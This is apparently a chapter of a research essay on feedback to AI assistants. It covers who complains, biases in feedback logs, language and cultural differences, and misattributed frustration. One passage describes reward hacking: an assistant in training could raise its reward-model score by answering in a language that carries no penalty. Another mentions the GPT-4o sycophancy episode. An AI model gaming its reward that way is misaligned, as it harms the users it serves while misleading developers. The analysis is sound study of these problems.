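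Abandonment was especially common among the five inexperienced users, because they hadn't known they could correct the assistant or because, as they pointed out, it had never asked them to. Sixteen volunteers are too few to show how widespread this is, but the finding means that some users stay silent for reasons unrelated to how serious the problem was.

In the interviews, not noticing errors was also hard to separate from not caring about them. Several experienced users admitted they skip checking when short of time. One called it "more of a gut check", and another sometimes pasted the reply straight into their work. These users miss errors partly because checking takes effort.

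### Is it worth complaining?

*Feedback by Design* draws on a finding from organisational psychology that people give detailed feedback when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort and social drawbacks. The economist Albert Hirschman described a related choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm's product gets worse, customers can leave ("exit") or complain ("voice"). Loyal customers are more likely to stay and complain. If leaving is easy, the firm gets fewer complaints, and the first to go are often the people who care most about quality and would have complained most effectively.

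The same reasoning applies to a single reply. Suppose that a good answer is worth $V$ to the user and the flawed one they have is worth $a$. A complaint costs $c$ in time and effort and produces a good answer with probability $q$; otherwise the user keeps what they have. The expected value of complaining is then

$$a + q(V - a) - c.$$

Users complain only if complaining is worth more to them than both $a$, the value of putting up with the flawed answer, and $E$, the value of going elsewhere.

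Suppose $V$ is 10, $c$ is 1, $E$ is 6.5 and $q$ is 0.4. If a slightly flawed answer is worth 9, complaining yields 8.4, so the user says nothing and carries on. If the answer is worth 6, complaining yields 6.6, slightly more than the 6.5 from leaving, so the user complains. If the answer is nearly useless and worth 2, complaining yields only 4.2, so the user leaves. Only users whose answers are worth between about 5.8 and 7.5 complain, so neither the worst answers nor the mildly disappointing ones draw complaints. If a better alternative comes along and $E$ rises to 7.5, complaining is never the best choice.

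The value of 0.4 for $q$ is close to what Kim and colleagues found. Their participants tried to solve 66% of the problems they reported and solved 28%, so about 42% of attempts succeeded. (The paper also gives 58% as the success rate for attempts, but this doesn't fit its other figures and looks like the failure rate.) Participants also rated pointing out errors as one of the less effective tactics, with an average of 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 6.0 for restating what they wanted. Users who learn this from experience have good reason to stop saying "that's wrong". Similarly, one interviewee in *Feedback by Design* said that once a type of task had taken seven prompts, they probably wouldn't try it again.

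Zhang, Liang and Wu (2024), in *When chatbots fail*, identified four ways customers cope when a service chatbot fails: looking for support, tackling the problem, accepting it and withdrawing. Customers who accept the problem or withdraw give the company little feedback. *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) reports that when the system misunderstood what users needed, about 64.3% gave it more information, 17.1% switched to a human agent and 9.7% quit. Few quit, presumably because often only one company can solve a customer's problem. This agrees with Hirschman's account, in which people speak up more when leaving is harder.

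### Where the comparison with customers breaks down

A customer who complains to a shop expects a person to read the complaint and perhaps change something for everyone. Someone who corrects an assistant usually wants only that answer fixed, and may not know that the correction could help other users. Having no human listener should make complaining easier, since there are no feelings to hurt, but it also removes the cues that prompt people to explain themselves. One participant in *Feedback by Design* said that a person who hasn't understood looks confused, while an assistant gives no such sign.

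Leaving is also easier than in Hirschman's examples. A dissatisfied user can ask another assistant the same question within seconds or finish the job by hand, then return to the first assistant the next day. A shop can notice that it is losing customers because its sales fall, but the company behind an assistant sees no noticeable loss of revenue when a user abandons one conversation and keeps their account.

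Besides exit and voice, a dissatisfied user can open a new chat and ask again. This takes almost no effort, and it often works because the replies vary. If the developer doesn't link the two conversations, the first looks abandoned and the second looks like a success.

### What happens when feedback is easier to give

If effort keeps people from giving feedback, an interface that makes it easier should elicit more. *Feedback by Design* describes one such interface, FeedbackGPT, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Users could highlight a passage and comment on it, undo a step, compare two versions side by side, or open a side panel where the model asked questions to help them work out what was bothering them. Twenty people each did one writing task with FeedbackGPT and another with ordinary ChatGPT, spending at least 20 minutes on each.

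When people used FeedbackGPT, 58% of their feedback messages referred to the goal of the task, compared with 32% when they used ChatGPT. The share that specified what to change was 91% with FeedbackGPT and 66% with ChatGPT. Messages to FeedbackGPT were also more than twice as long, averaging 585 characters against 242, although some of the extra length may be the highlighted text that the interface attached to each comment. They were not significantly clearer. Two people restarted their conversation with ChatGPT, and none did with FeedbackGPT.

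Participants found it easier to give feedback with the interface, but their ratings of the finished text and of their own productivity hardly changed. Nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them. The interface made each comment more useful to the model, but did not clearly make the effort worthwhile for the user.

The experiment provides less evidence about silent users, because everyone in it had agreed to work with an assistant for a fixed time on a task that required feedback, so nobody could leave after the first reply. The team also admitted only people already familiar with chatbots, recruited through technology companies and universities. That excluded people like the five in the interviews who hadn't known they could answer back. A single sentence from the assistant asking whether its reply was right might help such people more than a set of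 editing tools.

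## Which users give feedback?

If inexperienced users rarely correct an assistant, the feedback in a log comes disproportionately from experienced ones. The feedback is also skewed because groups differ in how likely they are to use an assistant, and users differ in how often they open it and how readily they react when they do, and the effects of these differences multiply.

Take an invented assistant with 1,000 users. Fifty are heavy users, who have 100 conversations each in a month, and the other 950 have five each. Heavy users comment on 4% of their conversations and light users on 1%. For every comment from a light user, the log then contains

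$$\frac{50}{950}\times\frac{100}{5}\times\frac{4\%}{1\%}\approx 4.2$$

comments from heavy users. The first fraction compares the numbers of people, the second their conversations and the third their response rates. Heavy users are 5% of the people, but they have 51% of the conversations (5,000 of 9,750) and write 81% of the comments (200 of about 248). If every conversation within a group is equally likely to draw a comment, about 49 of the 50 heavy users will comment at least once during the month. Only about 47 of the 950 light users will.

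### Who uses assistants, and how often

Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) shows the first two differences in the United States, based on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults. The last column below is the third column divided by the second.

| Age | Use chatbots | Use them daily | Daily users as a share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 31% | 47% |
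| 30–49 | 61% | 34% | 56% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 19% | 45% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 7% | 30% |

Adults under 30 are about three times as likely as those over 65 to use a chatbot, and among chatbot users, the younger group is about one and a half times as likely to use one every day. Adults under 30 are therefore more than four times as likely to be daily users, a difference that exists before anyone gives feedback. *The Gender Gap in AI* (Park, 2026) reports from the same survey that American men and women are now equally likely to use chatbots, but men use them more often.

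The gender mix of ChatGPT's users worldwide has changed quickly. In early 2023, roughly 80% of weekly users had typically male names (Harvard, 2025). OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that, among users whose names the company could classify, 37% had typically feminine names in January 2024 and 52% did in July 2025. The share of requests from people with feminine names also rose, from 42.2% in July 2024 to 51.8% in September 2026, according to Rijo's (2026) analysis of OpenAI's data in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*.

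The users are also getting older. Over the same period, the share of requests from people aged 18 to 24 fell from 39.3% to 30.6%, and the share from people over 65 tripled, though only to 2.7%. (The 46% that United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives for young adults covers ages 18 to 25, so it doesn't belong in this series.)

Reactions collected in 2023 therefore came from a younger and more male group than today's ChatGPT users, and a reward model trained on them would have learned mostly from that group. OpenAI's sample also excludes minors, business accounts, deleted accounts and anyone who has refused to let the company train on their conversations. Complaints from people who refuse are missing from the training data as well.

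Programmers may be leaving the consumer log too. Rijo reports that the share of requests for technical help, meaning coding, data analysis or maths, dropped by about two thirds, from 13.5% to 4.6%, in a sample that excludes Codex, OpenAI's separate coding agent. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) suggests that technical work is moving to Codex. Potts and Sudhof found visible failures most typical of software development, so a log without it would probably contain fewer complaints even if the assistant were no better.

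### Who presses the buttons

Evidence on the third difference, who reacts, is older and weaker. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports a May 2023 survey of 526 people who had used ChatGPT. Of these, 76.0% had given a thumbs up or down, 62.9% had rated a regenerated reply against the original, and 29.0% had typed a comment in the box that opened after a thumbs up or down. These are all forms of explicit feedback, and people who object in the conversation itself may be a different group.

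The 76.0% doesn't estimate how many ChatGPT users press the buttons, because Cooper and Zafiroglu sought out people who had given feedback. They advertised on their own social media accounts and on forums for developers and ChatGPT enthusiasts. They then recruited more participants through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, using a screening questionnaire that asked about giving feedback. More than half of those who had used the thumbs said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT. In Cider Chat, the assistant for software developers, only about 2% of conversations received a thumbs up or down.

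The respondents were unusual in other ways. More than three quarters were under 35, 63.1% were men, and 41.0% had used tools for AI, machine learning or data science before ChatGPT. Twelve were 55 or older, and nine lived in Asia. Cooper and Zafiroglu warn that the sample does not represent ChatGPT users or the users who give feedback.

Comparisons within the sample are somewhat safer. Cooper and Zafiroglu measured them with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one:

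$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,(k-1)}}.$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how far the counts in a table are from what we would expect if the two characteristics were unrelated, $n$ is the number of people, and $k$ is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. For a yes-or-no question such as "have you ever used the thumbs?", $k-1$ is 1.

Frequent users, particularly daily ones, were more likely to have used the thumbs (V = 0.166). People who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written a comment (0.154). Commenting also varied by region (0.192), though Cooper and Zafiroglu don't report which regions had more commenters. These associations are modest. A V of 0.154 here corresponds to a gap of about 15 percentage points, for example 47% of people with earlier AI experience writing comments against 32% of the others.

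Cooper and Zafiroglu tested eight user characteristics against the kinds of feedback, and only these three associations remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Neither age nor gender predicted who gave feedback. However, the survey included only twelve people over 55, so it was unlikely to detect a difference in that age group. It also recruited people because they had given feedback, which makes any difference harder to find.

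The survey asked whether people had *ever* used the thumbs, so the link with frequency could arise because daily users have had more chances, even if they are no more willing to react. If everyone rated 1% of their conversations, someone with 100 conversations would have a 63% chance of having rated at least one, and someone with five would have a 5% chance. The survey therefore can't show that heavy users have a higher response rate, which is the assumption behind the 4% and 1% in the invented example.

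When asked why they wrote comments, people put contributing to AI development well ahead of every other motive, with a weighted score of 159 against 32 for raising social or ethical concerns. The comments therefore came largely from people who were interested in the technology and wanted it to perform better, rather than from people airing grievances.

Cooper and Zafiroglu also asked the people who had used none of the three features why not, and 78 answered. The most common reason was not knowing that the features existed (27), followed by a lack of time or interest (21) and being satisfied (17). Seven were unsure how to give feedback, and one was dissatisfied but thought that feedback would change nothing. A sample this small gives only a rough ranking, and the buttons have changed since. But if nearly half of the people who gave no feedback didn't know about the features or how to use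 them, their silence had nothing to do with the quality of the replies.

### Skilled users and novices

Experience seems to matter most for typed reactions. Potts and Sudhof studied AI fluency, or skill in working with an assistant, by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the user's fluency in about 27,000 English WildChat conversations as minimal, low, moderate or high. The model counted behaviours such as refining a request over several messages in the user's favour, and others, such as accepting replies passively, against them. Other models labelled failures in the same conversations, using the method from the larger study of invisible failures.

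Fluent users had more failures. The table compares the most and least fluent users, excluding two large blocks of unusual traffic. The last two rows follow from the first two.

| | Minimal fluency | High fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Share of these in which the failure was invisible | 85.6% | 22.1% |
| Conversations with a failure the user reacted to | 3.5% | 50% |
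| Conversations with a failure and no reaction | 20.5% | 14% |

Conversations with highly fluent users were 2.7 times as likely to contain a failure, and about 14 times as likely to contain one that drew a reaction. If both groups had equal numbers of conversations, fluent users would account for 73% of the failed conversations and 93% of those with a visible complaint.

Potts and Sudhof attribute fluent users' extra failures to harder tasks. On a scale from 1 to 5, average task complexity was 3.1 for the most fluent users and 1.5 for the least fluent. Complaints in a log will therefore tend to concern long, demanding tasks. A developer who worked through them would improve the assistant for people who already use it well, and would rarely learn about novices who asked a simple question, got a poor answer and left.

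Some of this difference between users follows from the definitions. The model rated fluency from the same conversation in which the failure occurred, so users who objected to an error raised their own rating by objecting. Potts and Sudhof fitted a statistical model that controlled for conversation length, task complexity and the number of fluent behaviours, and fluency still predicted visible failures. Conversation length therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the circularity remains. A better test would measure users' skill before the conversation and then count how often they objected.

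The ratings also describe conversations, not people. Someone who asks a one-line question at lunch and spends the afternoon refining a grant proposal would appear once as a novice and once as an expert. If they don't react to the first answer, it may simply not have mattered much to them. Still, the direction of the result agrees with the interviews in *Feedback by Design*, where inexperienced users often didn't know that they could correct the assistant. The share of conversations in the log with minimal fluency rose between 2023 and 2025, even when the unusual traffic is excluded.

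Heavy users are probably also more skilled, which would compound the imbalance. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Practice doesn't guarantee skill, but it gives people time to discover that an assistant will accept corrections.

### Who is in the public logs

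The public logs lack the information needed to correct for any of this. Neither WildChat nor LMSYS-Chat-1M records users' age, gender or experience, and some people used software to send messages through WildChat.

One user seems to have connected WildChat's service to a group chat in the online game Blockman Go. Potts and Sudhof estimate that this produced more than 200,000 conversations in WildChat-4.8M. Their sample includes 1,654 of them, all from April to July 2025, which make up about four in ten of the sampled conversations from those months. The model rated 64% of the 1,654 as minimal fluency. A study of "novices" in this part of the log that didn't remove these conversations would largely be a study of one game's players, using one person's software.

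These imbalances matter only if people prefer different replies. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do in *The PRISM Alignment Project*, a dataset that links each rating to the person who gave it. They asked 1,500 people from 75 countries about their backgrounds and values, then had them score replies from 21 language models in 8,011 conversations. Preferences varied between individuals and between groups, and the ranking of the models depended on who was in the sample and what they talked about.

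PRISM's participants rated replies because the researchers asked them to, so the project can't show who would have reacted unprompted. It also sought out value-laden and controversial subjects, where people disagree most. People probably disagree less about soup recipes, but one cook wants only the quantities and another wants the reasons, and an assistant trained mostly on feedback from one will annoy the other.

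### Counting people, conversations or comments

Suppose the developer of the invented assistant is deciding whether to shorten its replies. Among heavy users, 70% of comments favour shorter replies, and among light users 30% do. Assume for now that the people who comment are representative of their own group. The answer then depends on what the developer counts.

| Each counts once | Weight of heavy users | Support for shorter replies | What the figure estimates |
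|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | 81% | 62% | Opinion among the comments received |
| Conversation | 51% | 51% | Share of conversations in which the user would prefer a shorter reply |
| User | 5% | 32% | Share of people who prefer shorter replies |

Counting every comment equally is the default because it requires no further information, and training a reward model with equal weight on every reaction does the same. The resulting 62% describes only the comments. It would change if heavy users commented more, even if nobody changed their mind. Counting comments is still useful for finding faults, since a single comment can reveal a bug regardless of who wrote it.

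Counting conversations suits a developer who wants to know how the assistant performs across all its traffic. The developer divides each group's comments by its response rate, so that a heavy user's comment stands for 25 conversations and a light user's for 100. Counting users is better suited to finding out whether the assistant serves the people who rely on it. It weights someone who asks one question a week the same as someone who works with the assistant all day, which is fair in one sense, but the second person has far more at stake in each change. A company could reasonably count conversations to choose the default length and let heavy users set their own.

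Counting users rather than comments also makes the estimate less precise. A heavy user writes four comments a month on average, so each comment represents a quarter of a person. A light user writes 0.05, so each comment represents 20 people and gets 80 times the weight. The 47 or so comments from light users therefore determine nearly the whole estimate. The 248 comments carry about as much information as 53 equally weighted ones would, and the margin of error roughly doubles, from ±6 percentage points to ±12.

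All of these calculations require knowing which conversations belong to the same person. A company with registered accounts mostly knows this, but WildChat's hashed IP addresses are a poor substitute for accounts.

Reweighting whole groups, or post-stratification, also depends on the assumption that the 47 light users who commented resemble the 900 who didn't. If light users write mainly when a reply is too long, 30% is too high even for them, and giving their comments more weight will carry that error into the final figure.

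## Do complaints and thanks differ across languages and cultures?

A log always shows which language a user wrote in, even if it doesn't record their age or experience. If a developer finds more complaints per reply in Polish than in Spanish, the assistant may be worse in Polish. But Polish speakers may also express dissatisfaction more plainly, or be more likely to express it at all, and the developer can't tell these explanations apart using the log alone.

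### Why the same complaint can sound different

The best-known account of these differences is Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's politeness theory, first published in 1978. It starts from "face", the public image that people want others to respect. People want approval (positive face) and want to act without others imposing on them (negative face). A complaint threatens the listener's positive face, and a request threatens their negative face.

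A speaker can deliver such a threat bluntly, soften it with friendliness or deference, hint at it, or keep quiet. The man with the soup recipe could write "Wrong, one onion", "Great list, let's make it one onion though", "Sorry, could it perhaps be one onion?" or "Three onions seems a lot". He could also say nothing and use one onion. His dissatisfaction is the same in all five cases, but a detector that looks for words like "wrong" would find only the first.

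In the theory, speakers become more indirect as the weight $W$ of the threat grows:

$$W_x = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R_x.$$

Here $D$ is the social distance between speaker $S$ and hearer $H$, $P$ is the hearer's power over the speaker, and $R_x$ is how serious an imposition the act $x$ is in that culture. The terms have no units, so the sum can only rank situations. Cultures can judge each term differently, and so can two people in the same family.

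An assistant has no face to lose and no power over the user. If people treat it as a machine, the theory predicts blunt complaints everywhere and smaller differences between cultures than in conversations between people. If they keep their usual manners, the differences persist. The linguists Sachiko Ide and Yoshiko Matsumoto raised another objection, that Japanese speakers often choose polite forms because their social position calls for them, without weighing any threat to face. A polite verb ending in a Japanese message may therefore be no evidence of what the user thought of the reply.

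### How far apart are two cultures?

British and American people interpret thanks slightly differently, even though they share a language. In *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication* (Machino, Hofer and colleagues, 2025), 23 British and 26 American participants read short scenes. In one, Amy tells her friend Lisa that Lisa's baking tips were "very helpful", and the participant judges how helpful Amy found them. Each person rated 35 sentences containing "slightly", "kind of", "quite", "very" or "extremely", and 35 without any such word.

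British and American participants ranked the five words in the same order of strength. "Very" added 0.28 standard deviations more strength for the British participants than for the Americans, and "quite" added 0.28 less. The groups did not reliably differ on the other three words. "Quite" was weaker for the British participants only with unfavourable words such as "boring" and "difficult". An American annotator might therefore overestimate the strength of a British user's complaint that an answer was "quite difficult" to follow.

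Politeness explained only part of this. When 39 other participants read the same judgments as a narrator's description instead of as something one person said to another, the gap for "very" closed but the gap for "quite" remained. This suggests that "quite" has a different literal meaning in the two countries. In a third experiment, 40 people rated how polite the sentences were, and national differences in those ratings didn't account for the differences in interpretation.

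A gap of 0.28 leaves the two groups mostly overlapping. Suppose, for illustration, that ratings in each country follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one on the same scale. The curves then share about 89% of their area, and a random British rating of "very" exceeds a random American one only 58% of the time. Knowing someone's country would barely help a detector interpret a single message, but the average gap would show up clearly in totals over a million messages.

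Variation within one language can be much more visible. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human–AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner, 2026) analysed 30 chats in which British and American participants followed a recipe with help from a cooking assistant secretly played by a person. Sixteen participants were "hyper-efficient", writing things like "next" and rarely thanking the assistant. Six asked many questions and were sometimes polite, seven regularly thanked and praised the assistant, and one was polite throughout and even apologised to it. The grouping used total counts of each behaviour, so people who wrote more could look more polite. Still, a developer who counted thank-yous would find few signs of satisfaction from the 16 hyper-efficient participants, even if their meals turned out well.

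How people write also affects the replies they get. Elsweiler and colleagues simulated 18,000 cooking conversations in which one language model played a user in one of five styles and another played the assistant. Replies to users who asked engaged questions were up to 90% longer and had up to 38% more pieces of information than replies to hyper-efficient users. If a language community tends towards one style, its members may receive different replies, so some of the difference in satisfaction between communities may be real. The simulation can't show which replies people would prefer, and someone in the middle of cooking may well want the short one.

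### What the public logs show by language

*An bhfuil Gaeilge agat?* (Creo, 2024) is the largest comparison of languages in the public logs, covering about 781,000 conversations in 28 European languages from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Conversations averaged 3.7 messages in English, 3.2 in Hungarian, 4.8 in Italian and 5.8 in Croatian, counting both user and assistant messages. Some languages have few conversations, so one persistent user can move their averages.

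These differences affect how much feedback a log can contain. If users write half the messages, the average Hungarian conversation has about 0.6 user messages after the first, and the average Italian one about 1.4. Even if both groups were equally satisfied and equally ready to complain, the log would contain more than twice as many complaints per Italian conversation as per Hungarian one, because Italian users have more chances to react in writing. Counting complaints per follow-up message removes most of this distortion.

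Creo also ran a sentiment classifier on each user's first message, which comes before any reply from the assistant. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average positive score was 0.25 in French and 0.11 in German. A developer who found the same gap in later messages might conclude that the assistant pleases French users more. The assistant's first replies showed a similar gap, 0.31 against 0.15, so the cause may be the topics or the classifier's handling of French rather than French users being more polite. Subtracting the first message's score from the scores of later messages would be a simple check.

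To compare satisfaction, Creo trained a second classifier on 1,000 hand-labelled exchanges, each with a request, a reply and the user's next message. It agreed with the labels 82% of the time, against 59% for always guessing the most common label. It rated speakers of Romance languages as more satisfied, and speakers of Bulgarian, Greek and Hungarian as less satisfied. It labelled about 72% of some 5,300 Italian exchanges as satisfied, but only 45% of about 240 Greek ones. That gap is too large to be chance, but the classifier infers satisfaction partly from the user's wording. If satisfied Greek users tend to ask their next question without saying thanks, they would look less satisfied than satisfied Italians who say "grazie". The average language also had only 37 labelled examples, so the classifier may make more mistakes in some languages than in others.

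### When users in four languages supply the labels

Saito and colleagues avoid that circularity because their labels come from the users themselves. Besides English, they tested Polish and Spanish conversations from the same collection and gathered new Japanese ones through a crowdsourcing site. The table gives the scores of their detector for unusual messages, which compares text embeddings from an OpenAI model.

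| Language | Conversations | Dissatisfied messages | Random ranking | User's message alone | Plus the assistant's reply | Plus the user's previous message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 107 | 147 of 824 | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.5% | 32.8% |
| Polish | 20 | 20 of 152 | 13.2% | 15.9% | 37.5% | 16.7% |
| Spanish | 6 | 6 of 29 | 20.7% | 25.6% | 41.0% | 30.6% |
| Japanese | 26 | 50 of 192 | 26.1% | 31.7% | 35.4% | 30.7% |

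In all four languages, the user's message alone did only slightly better than chance. The user's previous message helped most in English, and the assistant's reply helped most in the other three. Saito and colleagues suggest that people may express dissatisfaction differently across languages and cultures, but they call the test exploratory.

The Spanish data support only limited conclusions. Each of the six dissatisfied messages accounts for a sixth of the score, so moving one from last place to first would raise the score by at least 13 percentage points. The choice of numerical representation matters as much. Adding the previous message raised the Spanish score in the table, but lowered it from 38.5% to 23.5% when a Spanish language model produced the representation.

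Only English had enough data for the detector to learn from a separate set of messages first. The Japanese conversations also came from different recruits and probably from a later version of ChatGPT, since one reply gives the situation "as of 2025" and the older collection dates from 2023. A difference between Japanese and Polish could therefore come from the language, the participants, the model or the detector.

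Two cases are more informative than the averages. A Polish user asked ChatGPT to work out how many seats three parties would win under the d'Hondt method. It explained the method, and the user repeated the request almost word for word. The user had marked the reply as dissatisfying, but the detector missed the dissatisfaction because the message had hardly changed. A Japanese user asking about a television drama answered a reply with "No, that's the one currently airing on terrestrial television." Nearly any annotator would call this a correction, but the user hadn't marked the reply as dissatisfying.

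Saito and colleagues suggest that dissatisfaction may be less explicit in Japanese, citing research in which Japanese speakers disclosed less about themselves than English speakers. But the user in their Japanese example objected openly and was apparently still content. That doesn't fit their explanation well, but it does fit the simpler one that a correction can be an ordinary part of getting something done in any language.

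### Equal satisfaction, unequal thumbs

Differences in how often people react can mislead a developer even if every detector works perfectly. Suppose speakers of two languages are each satisfied with 85% of an assistant's replies. Satisfied users never press thumbs down. Dissatisfied users press it 2% of the time in the first language and 6% of the time in the second. The rates per reply are

$$0.15\times 0.02 = 0.3\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.15\times 0.06 = 0.9\%.$$

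In 100,000 replies per language, the developer sees 300 thumbs down in one and 900 in the other. The same counts would appear if 7.5% of replies disappointed people in the first language and 22.5% in the second, and disappointed people in both pressed the button 4% of the time. Collecting more thumbs makes both counts more precise, but it doesn't help the developer tell whether the languages differ in how often replies disappoint people or in how often disappointed people press the button.

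A reward model that learns to predict thumbs down from the text will correctly predict three times as many in the second language. The mistake is to treat the prediction as a measure of quality. If the model lowers the score of every reply in that language by $b$, the penalty cancels whenever the developer compares two replies in the same language:

$$(r_A - b) - (r_B - b) = r_A - r_B.$$

The assistant can still learn which of two Croatian replies is better, for example, because both carry the same penalty. The penalty matters when the two replies are in different languages and only one carries it. An assistant in training could then raise its score by answering in the language without the penalty. Nearly every reply in the log is in the user's language, so the reward model was trained on few angry reactions to a language switch and may not give such a reply a lower score.

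A reward model's scores can depend on where a reply seems to come from. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) reports that the Starling 7B reward model gave higher scores to replies claiming to come from English-speaking Western countries and lower scores to those claiming to come from the Middle East and Africa. This doesn't show that differences in how often people complain caused the gap.

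### Did Croatian users silence a chatbot?

An often-repeated but unconfirmed story matches this mechanism. *Lost in Translation*, a blog post by the translation company Ciklopea, repeats the "popular story" that GPT "stopped speaking Croatian" because Croatian users had downvoted too many of its replies. The post gives no source, date or model version.

OpenAI added thumbs ratings to ChatGPT's training signals in its update of 25 April 2025. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former employee, as saying this was the first time it had done so. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI must have trained a reward model on single replies, since a thumbs rating applies to one reply and doesn't compare two. Such a model would include the language penalty in each reply's score. But OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, so if Lowe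 is right, the Croatian story must concern either those few days or some other use of the thumbs ratings.

Feedback is also used to test new models. OpenAI tries out promising models on a small share of users and compares figures such as thumbs ratings and usage. Suppose the second language in the example accounts for 10% of replies, which makes the overall thumbs-down rate 0.36%. If a new model answers that language so badly that its speakers stop using it, the rate falls to 0.30%. The new model appears to have cut complaints by a sixth, although none of its replies are better. The usage figures might reveal the loss of these users, but this would be much less likely for a language with 0.1% of the traffic.

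The story also assumes that Croatian users complain more readily than others, but a simpler explanation for the extra thumbs down is that the Croatian replies were worse. Ciklopea reports that language models mix up South Slavic languages, and gives an example of a Croatian sentence containing a word in Serbian Cyrillic. If Croatian replies had more errors of this kind, the complaints were accurate, and the sensible response was to improve the Croatian. In Creo's data, the classifier labelled about two thirds of the Croatian exchanges as satisfied, close to the English share, but there were only about 50 of them, too few to show which explanation is right.

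### The missing measurement

The two-language example assumes a rate at which dissatisfied speakers of each language react, but nobody seems to have published such rates with satisfaction measured independently of the reaction. The ChatGPT survey that found regional differences in written comments didn't measure satisfaction with particular replies. Creo's classifier infers satisfaction from the reaction. Saito and colleagues have independent satisfaction labels, but for too few people using languages other than English.

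A company could get the figures by asking a random sample of users in each language, soon after a reply, whether the reply had given them what they needed, then checking whether they had already reacted unasked. To tell a 2% reaction rate from a 6% one reliably, it would need answers from about 370 dissatisfied users per language. If 15% of replies disappoint, that means about 2,500 answers per language, a small number for a product with a billion users.

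Survey answers could also differ by culture, since some people avoid the ends of a rating scale and others hesitate to criticise when asked directly. To allow for this, the company could have everyone also rate the same few carefully translated sample replies, including some with planted errors. If Polish and Spanish speakers rated those alike, the company could be more confident that the remaining differences between them came from the assistant's replies.

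## When a user is frustrated, is the model at fault?

Asking people whether a reply gave them what they needed would show how many were dissatisfied, but not why. People can be annoyed after a good reply because the app is slow, the task is tedious or they forgot to mention something important. Feedback is misattributed when a developer attributes a reaction to the model's reply although something else caused it.

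The table sorts invented messages that the man with the soup recipe might have typed by what each one is about.

| Target | Complaint | Praise |
|---|---|---|
| The reply | "No, one onion, not three." | "Thanks, exactly the amounts I needed." |
| The product around the model | "Why does the app keep logging me out?" | "I love that it reads the steps aloud." |
| The task | "I hate converting cups." | "This soup is so easy." |
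| Events in his life | "And now the cooker's broken." | "I got the job, so we're celebrating!" |
| Another person | "My sister left out half the steps." | "My grandmother's recipes are the best." |
| His own earlier message | "Sorry, I should have said it's for two." | "Asking for grams was a good idea." |

Only the messages in the top row are evidence about the reply, but a detector that relies on tone would count most of the others too.

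Product complaints are common with AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) lists user experiences such as slow responses, components that fail, and finished work that is hard to find, none of which a better-written reply would fix.

Blame is harder to assign when the user's own message caused the problem. If a user forgets to say how many people he is cooking for, for example, the assistant could still ask. A developer therefore has to consider whether a different reply would have prevented the complaint, and sometimes it would have, even when the user made the mistake.

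### A dataset that records the cause

Few datasets record what an emotion is about. *EmoWOZ* (Feng, Lubis and colleagues, 2021) is an early exception. It contains 83,617 user messages, labelled by people, from conversations about trains, hotels, restaurants and similar services. In most conversations, one paid worker played the customer and another played the booking system. In about 1,000 others, the customer talked to a real machine that often failed.

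The labels depend on whether the emotion is positive or negative, whether the user is polite, and whether the cause is the system, the user or an outside event. The last column gives the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of a classifier whose input included the earlier conversation.

| Label | Cause | All messages | Human operator | Machine | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None | 70.1% | 71.9% | 59.8% | 92.1 |
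| Satisfied | System | 21.0% | 23.8% | 3.9% | 89.1 |
| Dissatisfied | System | 6.1% | 1.3% | 34.8% | 61.7 |
| Abusive | System | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 41.7 |
| Apologetic | User | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.02% | 62.4 |
| Excited | Event | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 40.8 |
| Fearful, sad or disappointed | Event | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 30.1 |

Customers who talked to a human operator wrote 2,177 negative messages, 56% of them about their own mistakes or outside events. Customers who talked to the machine wrote 4,281, but only 17 (0.4%) were about those things. The machine gave people more to complain about, and Feng and colleagues suggest that people tell a machine less about their troubles because they don't expect sympathy. Current assistants fail less often and people confide in them, so today's logs may be closer to the conversations with human operators. But the customers were paid workers following assigned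 scenarios, so these percentages can't be applied to real users.

The 56% may also be too high. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), which presents a newer collection of customer-service conversations, objects that "apologetic" and "abusive" describe behaviour, not emotions, and that a politely frustrated customer might be labelled "apologetic". But even if every apologetic message were really a complaint about the operator, outside events would still account for more than one in six negative messages.

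The classifier was weakest on emotions caused by events, partly because it had few examples to learn from. Annotators also disagree about what caused an emotion. When the system reports that no attraction matches the user's criteria and the user is annoyed, one annotator may blame the lack of a match and another may blame the system for not suggesting an alternative.

Many detectors of user frustration don't try to identify its cause. *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (2024) prompts a model to answer yes or no on whether the user is frustrated during a conversation. The signs listed in the prompt include rejecting the system's suggestions and a long conversation in which the task stays incomplete. A traveller whose only train has been cancelled could show both signs even if the system works perfectly.

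### Pushback against coding agents

Some of the best evidence on complaints now comes from coding agents, which edit files and run commands in a software project. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to public logging. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns. Yet a language model that rated the sessions from 0 to 100 gave 87.5% of them at least 50, so users can push back often in a session that largely succeeds.

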